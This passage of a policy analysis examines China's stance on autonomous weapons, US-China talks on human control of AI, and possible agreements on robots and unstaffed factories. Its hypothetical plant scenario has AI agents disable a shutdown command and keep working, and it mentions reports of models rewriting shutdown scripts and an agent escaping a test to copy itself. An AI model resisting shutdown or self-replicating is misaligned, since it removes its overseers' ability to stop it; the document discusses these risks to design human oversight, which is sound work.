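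The 2025 resolution only called on the convention's members to finish the elements of a possible instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots called the approach modest and regretted that it didn't even require further consultations (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). A country that wanted a treaty soon could easily have supported it. The resolution also directed the work to the convention, where China has a veto, so a possible preference for keeping the subject there doesn't explain its abstention very well. Support remained high in 2026, when Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states in favour of that year's resolution.

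China has been less cautious about texts that don't single out autonomous weapons. In December 2025 the Assembly also voted to hold informal exchanges on military AI in general. Five countries voted against this, including the United States and Russia, which had opposed the earlier text too. Five others abstained, and China was in neither group. A third resolution demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, a year after Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use such weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, while China did not, though it may have abstained.

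China's support for the summits on responsible military AI, which are held outside the United Nations, has also been uneven. China endorsed the non-binding call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, but not the blueprint from Seoul in 2024 or the declaration from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The United States endorsed the first two documents but not the third.

### What Chinese diplomats say now

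China's general language on military AI has changed little. In November 2025, China told the convention's members that military AI should help maintain peace, comply with international law and keep accidental casualties low (China, 2025). The government's arms control white paper, published the same month, treated AI, outer space and cyberspace as emerging fields that need international security governance.

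Sun Lei, China's deputy ambassador to the United Nations, urged governments in September 2026 to approach military AI cautiously and avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race, The Straits Times reported. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, made the same appeal to the Security Council on 23 September. According to China Military Online, Fu also opposed using AI weapons for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate attacks on civilians, and said that humans must always keep final decision-making power.

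Fu objected to what armies might do with these weapons, but the demand for a final human decision could restrict the weapons themselves, depending on what counts as the decision. Requiring a person to approve each strike would rule out both swarms, while requiring only a human decision to launch would allow both. It is unclear from Fu's reported remarks which of these was meant.

Two months later Fu told the council that AI and unmanned systems could help keep the peace or escalate conflicts. In the same speech, reported in People's Daily's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), Fu objected to technological barriers and to stretching the concept of national security too far. Similar complaints have come up in the dispute over American chip controls.

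### The 2026 review conference

The convention's expert group agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons in early September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described this as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Because the group decides by consensus, China must at least have chosen not to block the text. It could do so without giving up its five features, because its diplomats had already separated the definition of autonomous weapons from the choice of which ones to prohibit, so they can accept a broad definition and still ask for a very narrow ban.

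Members then held a review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, they gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. The experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding, as 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) explains.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and said existing law already covers these weapons. Neither report says that China blocked the mandate. This is mildly to China's credit, but under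 a consensus rule, a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet when others are certain to block it.

### Sincere, self-serving or deliberately vague

The most charitable reading is that China is sincerely worried, but only about weapons that escape control altogether. The five features changed little between 2018 and 2022, and they fit what Chinese officials and scientists have written about runaway AI. China also offered a legally binding ban on at least one class of weapon, which is more than the United States has done. A narrow ban can still be useful if states adopt it before anyone has built the weapon. But this reading is hard to square with the abstentions, because a state that feared uncontrollable weapons could support treaty talks and argue for a narrow ban there.

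Another possibility is that China designed its position to constrain its rivals. A ban on use would matter more to a country that was often at war than to one that was still developing its weapons. By 2018 the United States had been fighting with drones for well over a decade, while China had not fought a major war since 1979. Chinese diplomats also use arms control to criticise Washington. In Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026), Sun Xiaobo, the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, blames the United States for the stalemate in arms control. But that speech was mostly about nuclear weapons. A ban that covers almost no real weapon would also do little to constrain the United States. China would benefit mainly in reputation, because it could say it had proposed a ban and the United States had not.

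CNAS favoured a third explanation in 2018, that China was keeping its position deliberately ambiguous. Its best evidence was that, on the day the delegation called for a ban, the Chinese air force released details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms and explore ideas for using them in combat. The contest didn't contradict the proposed ban, which covered only use, and the swarms were unlikely to have all five features. The military has since continued to develop unmanned systems. It displayed unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, though the display didn't show whether they choose their own targets.

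Deliberate ambiguity explains China's voting record better than the other readings. By abstaining, China avoids both committing to negotiate and being blamed for refusing. The gap between acceptable and unacceptable weapons also leaves its engineers plenty of room to develop autonomous weapons. But the ambiguity may be unplanned, since diplomats who want to look responsible and officers who want better drones could produce the same record without coordinating. The American government has also called for human judgement while opposing a treaty.

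These explanations are partly compatible, because officials may sincerely fear a weapon that nobody can stop and still want to keep every other option open. Rivalry gives both governments a reason to keep those options open. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of the UN's disarmament research institute appealed for pragmatic dialogue on AI warfare.

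The drafting in 2027 and 2028 should provide better evidence of what China wants. Its diplomats could agree to prohibit any lethal weapon that people cannot suspend, whether or not it is indiscriminate or able to learn. They already say such a weapon falls outside the acceptable category, so they would not have to change their principles, but the prohibition would rule out the second swarm.

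## What Chinese and US leaders have agreed about human control

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should stay in charge of certain weapons, and both governments published the agreement. Donald Trump also agreed to this with Xi in November 2026, according to his treasury secretary, but no written statement from the talks mentions it. Published statements matter because leaders rarely sign anything about AI. Each government usually publishes its own summary after a summit, and either can later deny a promise that appears only in the other's.

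### Bletchley and Geneva

On 1 November 2023, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models, and of unintended problems controlling systems whose aims differ from their developers' aims. The declaration is not legally binding. Its signatories promised to identify shared risks and develop domestic policies, but they didn't rule out any kind of AI.

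Chinese officials attended the Seoul summit in May 2024, but China did not sign the statement in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union listed AI that copies itself without explicit human approval among the possible severe risks. China probably did not object to the subject itself, since TC260 named self-replication in its own Framework four months later. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain, which had signed in Seoul, refused. A government's failure to sign one of these documents is therefore weak evidence of what it thinks about the risk.

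The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, a foreign ministry official responsible for North America, led the Chinese delegation, and officials from the White House and the State Department led the American one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round under Biden.

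### The sentence on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. In separate summaries, both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders also called for a prudent and responsible approach to military AI in general, but that wording is vague enough to allow very different policies.

Shortly before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that they were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control of nuclear warheads. At the meeting, they agreed only to start talks. Their statement in Lima a year later covered nuclear weapons but not autonomous weapons.

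Human control over nuclear weapons was much easier to agree on because neither government wanted to give it up. The United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions, and China's leaders are very unlikely to give a computer a decision that they reserve for themselves. Limits on drones that choose their own targets are harder to agree on because such drones are useful in war.

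The sentence also covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the work that leads up to it. Suppose an AI system reads satellite data and warns a president that missiles will land in twelve minutes. The president makes the decision, so a human is in control, but nearly everything the president knows about the attack came from the machine. When a UN resolution in 2025 demanded human control over nuclear command systems more broadly, the United States voted against it.

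The agreement also didn't require inspections, because neither side had a reason to cheat. Neither military would have let foreigners examine its nuclear command system. This makes the agreement a limited precedent. Governments would lose something by giving up a weapon or machine they wanted, so each would want to check that the other had given it up too.

### China's own proposals

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It calls on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control and to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. It also opposes using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to hold other countries back, an obvious reference to American chip controls. China has combined calls for human control with opposition to such restrictions ever since.

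Premier Li Qiang presented a longer Action Plan at WAIC in July 2025. Its safety proposals resemble TC260's: risk testing, stricter management for riskier systems, shared information about threats, and emergency response. Much of the rest is about spreading AI to more countries and industries. China proposed a new international body at the same conference.

A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the agreement a treaty, which makes it the most formal document in this section. Xinhua lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos among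 the members, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) adds Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Neither article lists the United States or any member of the European Union.

WAICO appears to have little power. In Xinhua's account of the agreement, its purpose is to promote cooperation and governance and to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Nothing in that account would let WAICO inspect a laboratory, impose a rule on a member or delay a model. It could still become a place to negotiate such rules, as TC260 suggested when it named the organisation as a platform for consensus on catastrophic risk. But those rules would not bind the United States, China's main competitor in advanced AI, unless it joined WAICO or accepted them separately.

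China Economic Review describes WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the United Nations system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres apparently didn't see it as a rival to the UN. He attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

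Xi opened WAIC the next day. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he called for laws, monitoring and emergency plans to "ensure that AI is always under human control". TC260 later copied these measures into the Framework. In 2023 the Initiative had given developers the task of keeping AI under human control, but Xi described measures that only governments can put in place. The speech didn't specify what the laws should prohibit or when a government should intervene.

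The promises in the speech were about development. Over five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, set up application centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. These benefits for WAICO's poorer members probably explain more of its appeal than concern about runaway AI does.

### The September 2026 summit

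Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. They discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Trade negotiators held the next discussion. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It was the first within the trade talks, but the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva more than two years earlier.

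Moving the AI talks to the trade negotiators has advantages, because they meet often and have a record of reaching agreements that both governments carry out. But they also bargain over tariffs and rare earths, so a dispute about either could interrupt the AI talks. They probably know little about how a model evades a shutdown.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. At the White House, he urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on it, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Their meetings produced no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a post for an American security institute. Each government instead published its own list of results.

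The seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers AI. The two countries would establish an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the dialogue and the channel in almost the same words, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the Chinese version. The similar wording is good evidence that the negotiators had agreed on a text, even if nobody signed it.

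One difference is the name used for AI. The White House calls it "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term, and says both sides agreed to use it, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese foreign ministry's list uses only "AI". The Chinese wording covers any AI system, and the White House seems to mean the same, but an American reader could easily think that the two governments had agreed to discuss only systems far more capable than people.

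Foreign Minister Wang Yi says in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) that the two presidents also agreed to jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. This goes beyond exchanging views, but neither government's published item on AI includes it. "Misuse and abuse" refers to what people do with AI, not to AI systems escaping human control.

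### What an incident channel could do

The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks. If an AI agent escaped from a test in Shanghai and started copying itself to servers in Virginia, it would look like a Chinese cyberattack to American officials. Chinese officials could quickly call to tell them that it was an accident and how to recognise the copies. Without the call, the Americans might retaliate while the agent continued to spread.

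That would require officials in Beijing to know about the escape, admit to it and trust the Americans with the details. The history of crisis lines between the two countries is discouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Kelly and colleagues' title is a sensible answer, since officials who already talk regularly are more likely to take a call in a crisis.

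Berkowitz notes that it's unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. If minor failures qualified, frequent calls would give each side practice, but companies would worry about revealing their weaknesses to a competitor. If only serious incidents qualified, the first call might come in the middle of a disaster. In either case, the channel would help governments respond to a loss of control but do little to prevent one.

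Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who sees the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The memorandum could matter if an autonomous drone strayed across a border, though it is not specifically about AI.

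### Shenzhen and Bessent's account

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the two leaders discussed superintelligence without going into what it means.

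Xi had used the same phrase at WAIC in July, so the Chinese account mainly restates China's position. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) presents human control as something Xi called for, not something Trump accepted. Trump's guardrails may mean human control or something quite different, such as keeping AI away from terrorists.

In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that might constrain AI. His position is compatible with guardrails between two countries, particularly ones without inspectors or deadlines, but it makes a wider treaty less likely. Xi, by contrast, has asked for a global framework based on consensus. The rivalry over technology also continued. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its controls on advanced AI chips just before the meeting, and Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in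 Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls were unresolved.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who had worked on the incident channel before the September summit, made the most specific claim a day later, in a television interview on 20 November. He said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the trip's major achievements, according to Lawder and Chiacu (2026), *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

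*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first rule covers every decision but requires only involvement, which could mean watching a screen. The second is stricter but applies only to major actions. A swarm of fifty drones that picks its own targets might satisfy both rules if a commander launched it and the attack was too small to count as major.

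Some headlines went further than Bessent did. Faisal's headline continues with "No Autonomous Strikes", which would rule out such a swarm altogether. Udinmwen (2026) is more careful in the body of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* than in its headline, and points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

Bessent's account is plausible, because both governments had already made similar statements about human judgement in war. Xi could have agreed to such a general statement without changing any Chinese weapon, so the agreement would be a modest achievement. The Lima sentence was narrower, but both governments published it, so a later US president can hold China to the exact words. Neither government can yet do that with Bessent's version.

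It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. On 29 September a Chinese spokesperson repeated that China was willing to continue exchanges through the dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the November round had happened. Officials may have met quietly or counted the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as that round.

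### Efforts led by others

China did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, and neither did the United States, Google or Meta. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, did. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported. With so few signatories and such loose promises, China's absence is weak evidence of its views on testing.

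Two later appeals will be harder for China to ignore. On 23 November, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Xi's July speech also called for a consensus-based framework "at an early date" and recognised the UN's role, but did not mention independent oversight. Chinese officials may ask who would choose the overseers, since the CAC has accused foreign testers of publishing false reports about other countries' models.

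A week later, British prime minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain plans to pursue it as G20 president in 2027. China belongs to the G20, so its diplomats will have to take a position. China seems to have published no official response to either appeal by 5 December. It could easily accept Burnham's principle that humans must always control AI, which is close to Xi's own wording, so its answer on independent checks would be more revealing.

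### Robots and factories in the texts

These texts and talks treat physical machines either as weapons or as useful applications of AI.

| Text or talks | Who stands behind it | On human control | On physical machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the US | Warns of problems of control | Transport, as a use of AI |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Both governments, in separate summaries | Humans decide on nuclear use | Nuclear weapons |
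| Initiative and Action Plan, 2023 and 2025 | China | AI stays under human control | Manufacturing and self-driving, as uses of AI |
| WAICO agreement, 2026 | 29 countries, including China | No specific rule reported | Nothing reported |
| September summit, 2026 | Both governments, in separate lists | Nothing specific | Nothing |
| Shenzhen guardrails, 2026 | Trump's remarks and China's account | AI stays under human control, in China's account | Nothing reported |
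| Shenzhen military understanding, 2026 | Bessent | Humans involved in military decisions | Weapons, by implication |

Xi came closest to the subject at WAIC, where he said AI is "moving from the digital world into the physical world". He called this a rare, historic opportunity and later praised China's intelligent manufacturing. He called for human control in the next part of the speech, which doesn't mention machines. Two months later, TC260 listed robots as a separate class of risk, but the foreign ministry's list of results from the September summit doesn't mention them.

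Bessent's formula would not cover a factory that built drones without workers, because production is not a military decision. The incident channel might be more flexible, because neither government has defined an "AI incident". If a faulty update from a Chinese manufacturer disabled the stop buttons on its robots in American warehouses, either government could decide to use the channel.

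## Whether this common ground could support limits on autonomous physical capability

Xi wants AI to stay under human control, and Chinese scientists have signed on to a rule against AI that copies itself. Neither Xi nor the scientists mentioned factories that run without people. A hypothetical factory of this kind helps to show how far their statements, and those of Chinese regulators and diplomats, would apply.

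### A plant that repairs itself

Suppose a Chinese company builds a plant that makes warehouse robots. AI agents in a rented data centre order the parts, schedule the work and book the deliveries. Two thousand robots assemble and pack the products, and some of them repair the others and replace worn conveyor belts. Nobody works on the site. The company's board approved the plant, a manager in another city can overrule the agents at any time, and the plant's robots have never hurt anyone.

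The plant makes 200 robots a month. It stays the same size if it keeps only enough of them to replace its worn-out machines. If it kept them all, none wore out, and output grew in proportion to the number of robots, its robot workforce would double in a little over seven months and be about ten times as large after two years. In practice, it would run short of chips, electricity or floor space long before then, and people still supply all of these.

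Suppose the manager then orders the plant to stop, but the agents have disabled the shutdown command, as some models in TC260's examples did, and keep working. The table compares how the main texts apply before and after that order.

| Text | Plant obeys the manager | Agents ignore the order to stop |
|---|---|---|
| The Framework on embodied AI | Covers accidents and faults that spread, but not working without people | Covers machines that go out of control |
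| The Framework on models that depart from expected behaviour | Does not apply | Applies |
| Beijing red line on replication | Applies on the strict reading, if the new robots carry AI of similar ability | The same, but the company can no longer point to the board's approval |
| Beijing red line on power seeking | Does not apply, since the company chose the growth | Applies if the plant keeps expanding |
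| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | The manager's override probably satisfies them | The agents depart from them, but they are only guidance |
| Draft standard for agent applications | Covers the agents in the data centre, but perhaps not software inside the robots | Requires an emergency shutdown, which has failed |
| Product liability | No defect or injury, so no claim | Applies if a defect harms someone |
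| China's definition of banned weapons | Does not apply, even if the plant makes armed drones | Does not apply |
| Xi's call for human control | Satisfied | Violated, with no penalty |
| Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks | Does not apply, since production is not a military decision | Does not apply |

The plant is within the Framework's scope because TC260 lists industrial production lines among the places where a fault could spread through a group of machines. A regulator could ask how the company would keep a bad software update on one robot from reaching the other 1,999. But the entries on robots would not prompt the regulator to ask whether people could take over the work.

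By some common standards, the unstaffed plant would be safer than an ordinary factory. More than 20 Chinese researchers and industry experts met in 2025 to discuss the safety of embodied AI. According to the China Computer Federation's meeting report (2025), they started from the danger that attackers would exploit a robot's hardware, software or data. They were concerned about injuries and breaches of privacy, but the plant would have nobody on the floor to injure and very little personal data to leak.

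It is also unclear which part of the system is autonomous. In an article on embodied agents, the law scholars Li Zhi and Chen Yingying (2025) count industrial robots as one type, but they distinguish machines that make their own decisions from automation that repeats a preset programme, which they call an extension of a tool. If the agents in the data centre make every decision and the robots only carry out fixed movements, the robots may count as ordinary automation, even though the plant would need no more people than if the robots made their own decisions.

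Lawyers at Han Kun avoid this difficulty by treating data, model, agent, physical action and feedback as one continuous system. They advise companies to review that system for privacy, important data, model and agent behavior, and supply-chain responsibilities. A regulator could extend the review to cover which jobs in the plant still need a person.

Several of the texts start to apply, or apply more clearly, once the agents disobey. By then the company can no longer send the workers home, which was its simplest remedy. Any agreement about autonomous physical capability would have to apply earlier, while the plant still operates as its owner wants.

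### What others have proposed

No government appears to have proposed an international limit on robots or unattended factories, so there is no official Chinese reply to one. The closest published idea comes from a closed meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries in London in December 2025. The Future Society reports that some of them wanted to forbid advanced AI models from controlling critical infrastructure, large financial services or the hardware the models run on. Under their proposal, AI could recommend an action in these areas but not carry it out without human intervention.

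These ideas had notable support at the meeting but no consensus. Participants also saw a political obstacle, because a country that is slow to automate its power grid or water supply may suffer serious economic and social harm.

The ban would cover a robot factory only if a government classed it as critical infrastructure, but it would stop the factory's AI agents from running the data centre that houses them. This is the most useful part of the proposal for limiting autonomous physical capability, because when an AI system maintains its own computers, people lose one of the main points at which they could stop it.

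China and the United States could begin with a much less demanding agreement. The five hypothetical agreements below are ordered from easiest to hardest.

### Notice of incidents involving robots

The two governments could tell each other about serious failures of AI-controlled machines that might recur in the other country. In civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes already notifies the country that built it. According to MLex (2026), participants at a 2026 summit in Singapore compared the safety problems of embodied AI with those of aviation and industrial systems, and leaned towards continuous testing and monitoring instead of a single certificate.

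The clearest Chinese support comes from the foreign ministry, which has published a commitment to an incident channel, and from TC260, which has called for early warning and emergency response. According to CCTV, companies in China should have procedures to detect a problem, find its source and deal with it. Extending this approach to a foreign government would require only a definition of "incident" that includes machines.

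China's robot exporters would have good reason to object. If Beijing reported that ten thousand humanoids shared a dangerous fault, American politicians could cite the notice as grounds for banning all Chinese robots. Companies may also be unable to explain what happened. Han Kun notes that a robot's maker, model supplier, cloud platform and local installer may be different firms, and tells clients to find out which of them holds the records of the model's outputs and the robot's resulting actions.

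The United States would have to report the failures of American machines on the same terms. It might also have to promise not to ban imports because of a notice alone. As a further concession, it could let safety repairs through its export controls, because controls and sanctions can interfere with remote updates, as the Han Kun lawyers note.

None of this would affect the plant while it ran well. The main benefit would be that officials who had already exchanged notices about faulty delivery robots would find it easier to discuss a plant that its owner could no longer control.

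### Stop functions that work without the network

If a plant's manager stops its robots by sending a command from another city, the stop will fail if the connection breaks or if the agents control the network and block the command. A local stop is a switch on the machine or in the building that cuts power to the motors, whatever the software is doing. TC260's reports of models that rewrote their shutdown scripts are the best argument for such switches, because a model cannot disable them by rewriting code.

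Chinese officials have supported the idea of a stop button for years. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that mankind must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments", as quoted by MIRI. TC260 later recommended one-click control, and the draft standard for agent applications includes emergency shutdown. TC260 notes that nobody can repair every copy of an open-source model at once. This is a good reason to build the stop into the hardware of robots that run such models.

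Requiring an off switch would conflict with fairly minor Chinese interests. Humanoid makers would have to design robots that go down safely when they lose power, and owners of unattended plants would worry about intruders pressing the switch. The army would want an exemption because an enemy could reach the switch on a combat robot. The US government would probably want the same exemption.

American officials would have to accept a common standard written partly by Chinese engineers, but local stops might partly reassure them. Han Kun tells clients to find out who can stop or update a robot remotely, and an American warehouse owner may not want someone in Shenzhen to have that control. Anyone standing beside the machine can use a local stop, so neither government has to trust the other with the power to stop it.

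In the unattended plant, however, the nearest person might be an hour away, and a maintenance robot might mistake a stopped machine for a broken one and restart it. The agreement should therefore require a person to restart the machines by hand. This would add little to the cost of most robots and would bring someone into the plant whenever something went seriously wrong.

### Human approval before AI-run plants make more machines

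A stricter agreement would forbid an AI-run plant from adding AI-run machines without a person's approval. The robots the plant keeps matter more than those it sells, because they let it grow. Each approval could cover a fixed number of machines for a fixed time. For example, the company might let the plant keep 20 replacements a month and require it to apply again each quarter for any more, so that one board decision could not authorise two years of compound growth.

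The strongest Chinese support for such limits is the Beijing red line on replication, which needs only a modest extension to cover such a plant. But its signatories were scientists, policy experts and executives, who could not commit the government. The official texts closest to the red line are the agent guidelines, which leave the final decision to the user, and the rules on ethical review, which require outside experts to examine research on some highly autonomous systems. No Chinese ministry appears to have applied either text to the growth of a factory.

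The agreement would conflict with China's own "AI+" policy, because a plant that must wait for permission to expand would take longer to fill a large order than a foreign competitor without such a rule. The U.S. government would have to limit how private factories expand, and American companies, which pay higher wages, may want unattended plants even more than Chinese companies do.

The plant's manager could also satisfy the rule without reading anything, by approving a whole year's machines in one afternoon. Participants in the London meeting warned that it is hard to tell whether a person supervising a military AI system is only "rubber-stamping" its decisions, and the same is true of factories. The Beijing signatories' requirement for human assistance would be harder to evade. If a technician had to install the controller in every robot the plant kept, the plant could not grow faster than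 technicians could install controllers.

Neither government would sign this agreement, or either of the next two, without some way to check that the other was complying.

### No unattended control of critical infrastructure

China has supported part of this idea since the first version of the Framework, in which TC260 advised users in key sectors to keep AI under human control and be ready to return to manual methods. The planned standard on agents' data would add human double-checks where necessary. The London proposal would go further by requiring a person to take part in every action.

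That rule would be too strict for some systems. When a tree falls on a power line, automatic equipment disconnects the line in a fraction of a second, and waiting for a person would make the grid more dangerous. A better agreement would allow automatic responses within limits that people set, and require enough trained staff to run essential services by hand. A government could test this once a year by having the operator switch off the AI for a day.

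Cost gives both countries a reason to oppose the staffing rules. Staff who spend most of the year watching a screen are expensive, and their skills fade unless they practise. China also hopes that automation will make up for a shrinking workforce. The United States would have to impose the rules on private utilities. It would also have to stop AI companies from letting their models maintain the data centres they run in, if data centres counted as critical infrastructure.

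Both governments have a self-interested reason to agree to limits. Each fears that the other's hackers will attack its power supply, and if AI can run a grid with no staff, so can an intruder who takes over the AI. Trained operators protect against both the intruder and the AI itself.

The agreement would not restrict the hypothetical plant, but it would keep people at the power station that supplies it. If the agents ignored an order to stop, someone could still cut off the electricity, so the agreement would probably protect human control better than the approval rule, even though it does not mention factories. It would offer less protection against a plant with its own generators.

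### Caps on robot numbers or autonomy

Although a cap on the number of robots would be the simplest agreement to state, it would be the hardest to negotiate because China has far more industrial robots than the United States. An equal limit at the American level would require China to scrap most of its robots, while a freeze at present numbers would preserve its lead. Naval powers faced this problem in 1922, when they fixed the ratio of their battleships. Japan accepted a smaller share than Britain and the United States, resented it, and abandoned the system in the 1930s.

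Counting robots would also fail to show how much a plant depends on people. A plant with 5,000 welding arms and 300 technicians depends on people far more than the hypothetical plant with 2,000 robots and no technicians. Negotiators could apply Li and Chen's distinction and count only machines that make their own decisions, but a software update can change a machine from one kind to the other overnight.

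Limiting how long a plant may run before it needs a person would make more sense. A limit of three days, for instance, would force companies to leave some essential task, such as replacing controllers, to human staff. There is little Chinese support for anything like this. A Chinese report on standards for agents lists "behavioral scope and autonomy constraints" and ways for people to intervene, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. But the report is mostly about data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and cascading failures, and it doesn't propose a limit on factories.

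Caps would conflict with almost every Chinese economic interest, including the five-year plan's use of embodied AI as a source of growth. The United States would have to accept either permanent second place in robots or a limit on its attempt to catch up. Neither government is likely to consider caps unless something has already gone badly wrong.

### How much official statements are worth

MIRI, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, makes the best case that Beijing would at least negotiate. In a July 2026 memo, it argues that Beijing has shown itself ready to discuss international rules for AI since at least 2017. It quotes the president, the premier, a vice premier, an ambassador and several scientists, over a period when China's relations with Washington were at times very bad. Ambassador Zhang warned in 2023 that AI might become "a runaway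 wild horse", three years before Xi called for measures against loss of control.

The most specific commitment in the memo is Xi's agreement with Biden in 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The rest is mostly statements of concern and offers to talk, and none of it names a machine or capability that China wants but would give up. The memo contains nothing about robots or factories. The closest it comes is Zhang's wish to ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur".

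American sceptics doubt even that China is willing to talk. One China specialist quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said that Beijing had used its talks with the Biden administration mainly to gather information, and had often sent diplomats with no technical knowledge of AI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that China would make strong international promises on AI safety or keep them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

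The specialist suggested checking whether Chinese technical experts come to the next talks. This is a good test because engineers from CAICT or TC260, unlike diplomats, could settle where the switch on a robot should go. But sending diplomats to a first meeting is normal, and both governments have since handed the subject to trade negotiators, who know no more about robots than diplomats do.

The sceptics' argument also applies to Washington. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a 2025 UN Security Council meeting that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international organisations to control AI centrally or govern it worldwide, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. China wants the UN to have the central role. A bilateral agreement would avoid this dispute, and Trump has accepted guardrails in principle, so Kratsios's words do not rule out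 any of the five. But they make it unlikely that other countries with large robot industries, such as Japan and Germany, would be bound by the same rules.

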